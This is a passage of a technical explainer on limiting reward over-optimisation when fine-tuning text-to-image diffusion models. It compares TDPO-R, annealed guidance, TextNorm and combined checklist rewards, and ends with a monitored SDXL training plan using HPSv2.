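This is close to the comparison missing from the studies of reward gradients, because AlignProp uses the reward's gradient, DDPO does not, and both had the same score. Both methods produced images that looked alike, though in different ways. But the only evidence is sample images that TDPO's developers selected, with no human votes.

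Results on held-out rewards give some evidence that TDPO-R limits over-optimisation. At a given Aesthetic Score, models tuned with TDPO-R had higher ImageReward scores than those tuned with DDPO or AlignProp. TDPO-R needed fewer scored images than DDPO to reach a given training reward, so this improvement does not depend on a lower training reward. It also did better than TDPO with a KL penalty, although that result may depend on the penalty's strength.

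It is less clear why TDPO works. In the update Zhang's team gives, the critic's prediction depends only on the image before the step. Subtracting it makes the policy gradient less noisy without changing its average direction, so TDPO should optimise nearly the same objective as DDPO. The benefit may come from the steadier updates or from the critic's errors. TDPO-R is promising, but treating it as a standard precaution would be premature until someone repeats the result with other models and human judges.

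### Blending the models during sampling

LoRA scaling and a KL penalty hold the model back at every denoising step. Annealed importance guidance, which Jena and colleagues introduced, does so mainly at the beginning. At each step it combines the noise guesses of the base model p and the tuned model q:

ε̂ = γ(t) · ε̂_p(zₜ, t, c) + (1 − γ(t)) · ε̂_q(zₜ, t, c)

The weight γ falls from 1 at the first, noisiest step to 0 by the last, so the base model determines the composition and the tuned model fills in the details.

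This division works because heavy noise hides the differences between images. If two clean latents are a distance m apart, the centres of their noisy versions are √αₜ · m apart, with noise of size σₜ around each. The separation relative to the noise is m√αₜ/σₜ, which is about 0.1m when αₜ = 0.01 and m when αₜ = 0.5. The sampler can still end at either image during the early steps, but the outcome is mostly settled by the later steps.

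The method needs no training, so a user can try several schedules for γ on one tuned model. It makes sampling slower. With classifier-free guidance, a step that uses both models needs four passes through the network instead of two. The schedule also cannot bring in the tuned weights too late, since Clark and colleagues found that they must be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change an image substantially.

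Jena's team tested annealed guidance, LoRA scaling and a KL penalty on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL, each tuned once on PickScore and once on HPSv2. They measured how varied the images were partly with FID and partly with a new measure:

spectral distance = Σᵢ (λᵢ − λᵢ′)²

An image network turns each image into a vector, and λᵢ and λᵢ′ measure how widely the base and tuned models' vectors spread in each principal direction. If tuning changes the style of every image but not how varied the images are, FID gets worse and the spectral distance stays near zero.

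For models tuned on PickScore, annealed guidance kept more variety at a given reward than LoRA scaling or the KL penalty did. Its advantage was smaller for models tuned on HPSv2. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty with PickScore, but the KL penalty tended to do better with HPSv2.

In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people saw nine images from each of two models side by side. They judged annealed guidance better than the unrestrained tuned model for variety and quality, and no worse at matching the prompt. This is better evidence than held-out scores, and seeing nine images at once let people notice when a model's images looked alike. But the study did not include LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so it does not show that people would prefer annealed guidance to remedies that need less compute.

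Annealed guidance has two predictable weaknesses. If the base model leaves out a requested dog, the tuned model usually takes over too late to add it. Jena's team found that images made with annealed guidance matched their prompts little better than the base model's did. The tuned model's style also remains, because that model controls the final steps. On photographic prompts, annealed guidance had slightly lower CLIP similarity than LoRA scaling because its images kept more of the tuned model's cartoon-like look.

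### Checking a score against contrasting prompts

Unlike the remedies described so far, TextNorm, from Kim and colleagues, changes the reward itself. It scores an image by how much better it fits its own prompt than similar prompts that describe something else. For "two dogs", the contrasting prompts might be "three dogs" and "two cats". For complicated prompts, Kim's team had a language model write the contrasting prompts, giving it common mistakes of text-to-image models as examples.

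If r(c, x) is the score of image x for prompt c, and c₁ to cₘ are the contrasting prompts, the new score is

exp[r(c, x)/τ] / {exp[r(c, x)/τ] + Σᵢ exp[r(cᵢ, x)/τ]}

where τ is a temperature. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, only differences between scores matter, here r(c, x) − r(cᵢ, x). A bias that raises an image's score equally under every prompt therefore cancels. In this invented example, the scores have already been divided by τ:

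| Image | "two dogs" | "three dogs" | "two cats" | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs, ordinary colours | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.84 |
| Two dogs, stronger colours | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Three dogs, stronger colours | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The original reward scores the picture of three dogs higher than the ordinary picture of two, and TextNorm reverses this order. TextNorm also doesn't increase the score for the stronger colours.

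To test it, Kim's team built the TIA2 benchmark, with 550 prompts and 50 images for each from Stable Diffusion v2.1. Three annotators labelled every image as a good or bad match for its prompt. The table gives the chance that a good match scores higher than a bad one, averaged over the prompts in each set:

| Reward | 100 mixed prompts | 150 counting prompts | 300 prompts with two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
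| CLIP similarity | 67% | 60% | 72% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 66% | 77% |
| PickScore | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| TextNorm | 79% | 81% | 84% |

The TextNorm row uses an ensemble, which averages the normalised scores from ImageReward and PickScore. For the mixed and counting prompts, it also subtracts a penalty when the two disagree:

ensemble score = mean − k · variance

The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone reached 76.4%. Contrasting prompts raised this to 78.0%, and the ensemble to 82.2%. With random prompts instead, the result fell to 64.1%, so the choice of prompts matters a lot. Kim's team tuned the temperature and the penalty on this benchmark, which may slightly inflate the results.

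They then tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on 30 of the prompts and had three annotators compare sets of four images. With supervised training on the highest-scoring images, TextNorm won on prompt match about twice as often as it lost, and image quality was similar or slightly better. With DDPO, prompt match improved more, but image quality got worse.

Kim's team attributes this to the benchmark, whose annotators mainly judged how well images matched their prompts. The formula could also explain it. If blur lowers a score equally under every prompt, TextNorm cancels that penalty, just as it cancels the bonus for colour. Training with TextNorm therefore needs a separate reward for image quality. TextNorm also cannot add information that the original reward lacks. For example, HPSv2 cannot distinguish "left of" from "right of", so contrasting the two would achieve little.

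### Hardening and combining rewards

Developers can also reduce a bias, such as HPSv2's preference for stronger colour, while training the scorer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a scorer trained to depend less on colour. Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks image models by users' blind choices between pairs of images, trained the scorer on about five million of these choices, while randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and saturation and adding noise.

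Giving the two images in a pair different random colour changes makes colour a less reliable clue to which one people chose, which weakens a colour bias but doesn't remove it. For example, if a linear scorer judged by saturation alone, changes that added as much variation in saturation as the images already had would halve its weight on saturation.

It did not make the scorer safe to optimise alone. When the team tuned FLUX.2-dev, a recent image model, on either this scorer or PickScore, the score kept rising while the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. The final recipe therefore adds two checklist rewards, both scored by a vision-language model. The first measures the share of the prompt's requirements that the image meets, using about 18 questions per prompt. The second checks that the image contains nothing the user would not want, but applies only when the prompt calls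 for a literal reading. It does not apply to "A country road in an Impressionist style", for example, because that prompt allows for flowers or a passer-by.

To put the three rewards on a common scale, the team subtracts from each reward its average over the current batch and divides the result by the reward's standard deviation. It then adds the three with equal weights.

Detectors look for exploits that the team has already seen, such as garbled text that nobody requested, or photorealism when the prompt asks for a cartoon. A simple penalty would give the model a new score to optimise. Instead, a detected exploit cancels any positive preference reward:

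new preference reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference reward, and v is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. When v = 1, the reward for an image with z = 2 drops to 0, and the reward for one with z = −1 stays at −1.

This veto is mild enough that an image with garbled text can still receive a positive total if it does well on the checklists, so training may reinforce the garbled text. The detectors also cannot catch exploits that nobody has noticed yet. ArtifactReward, described earlier, covers faults that make images look unrealistic in general, but the model can learn to satisfy it because it is part of the reward.

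The recipe raised FLUX.2-dev's leaderboard score from 1,133 to 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4, a stronger model, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, or about a 53% win rate, and the second score has a margin of error of 13 points. The gain for FLUX.2-dev is good evidence because it comes from blind human choices. But the scorer learned from votes on the same leaderboard, so people with other tastes might see less improvement. The leaderboard scores also measure the effect of the whole recipe, so they don't show how much the colour changes, the checklists or the veto contributed.

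Combining existing preference scorers is easier than using a checklist, and it helped in Shen and colleagues' inpainting experiments, but it doesn't remove the biases the scorers share. A checklist adds information the scorers lack, though it requires running a vision-language model on every training image.

### A plan for one SDXL run with HPSv2

This plan combines the remedies that need fewer resources. The settings marked "tested" come from the SDXL runs by Jena and colleagues, and the rest are judgement calls.

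| Setting | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SDXL without its refiner, training only LoRA weights | Tested |
| LoRA rank (the width of A and B) | 16 | Judgement |
| Training prompts | 50,000 from Pick-a-Pic | Tested |
| Reward gradient | Through the last sampling step only | Tested |
| Sampling | 25 steps, guidance scale 5 | Tested |
| KL weight λ | 10 | Tested |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | Judgement |
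| Longest run | 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs | Tested |
| Checkpoints | Every 12 minutes | Judgement |

The value of λ applies to NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, which Jena's team used. If another program multiplies HPSv2 by 100, or averages the squared differences over the latent's 65,536 values instead of adding them, λ must change by the same factor.

Before training, the developer sets aside 100 prompts and eight seeds, which gives 800 images per checkpoint. About half of the prompts should be for photographs, because HPSv2 tends to push models towards illustration. Some should specify counts and positions, some should include people, and a few should be for plain or gloomy images.

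At each checkpoint, the developer compares the images with the base model's and stops the run if any of these limits is crossed. All the limits are judgement:

| Measurement | Stop if it |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Rises by more than 2 points |
| ImageReward | Falls at two checkpoints in a row |
| Mean saturation | Rises by more than 0.05 |
| Diversity across seeds | Falls by more than 20% |
| Share of prompt requirements met | Falls by more than two standard errors |

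HPSv2 is limited because a gap of 2 points already implies a predicted preference of about 88% for the tuned image, so a larger gap would add little. ImageReward serves as the held-out reward because it is not built on CLIP. A vision-language model can check whether images meet the prompt's requirements by answering yes/no questions.

The developer then takes the last checkpoint within all the limits and generates images with its LoRA weights at full strength, 75% and 50%. This takes much less compute than training again with another λ. If the images at full strength look too alike, annealed guidance is also worth trying.

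People make the final choice, in at least 400 blind comparisons between grids of images from the base model and the scaled versions. The developer should report separate results for photographs and for pictures of people. If two strengths do equally well, the lower one is the better choice, because it stays closer to the base model. If no scaled version beats the base model, the developer should keep the base model, however much the HPSv2 score has risen.
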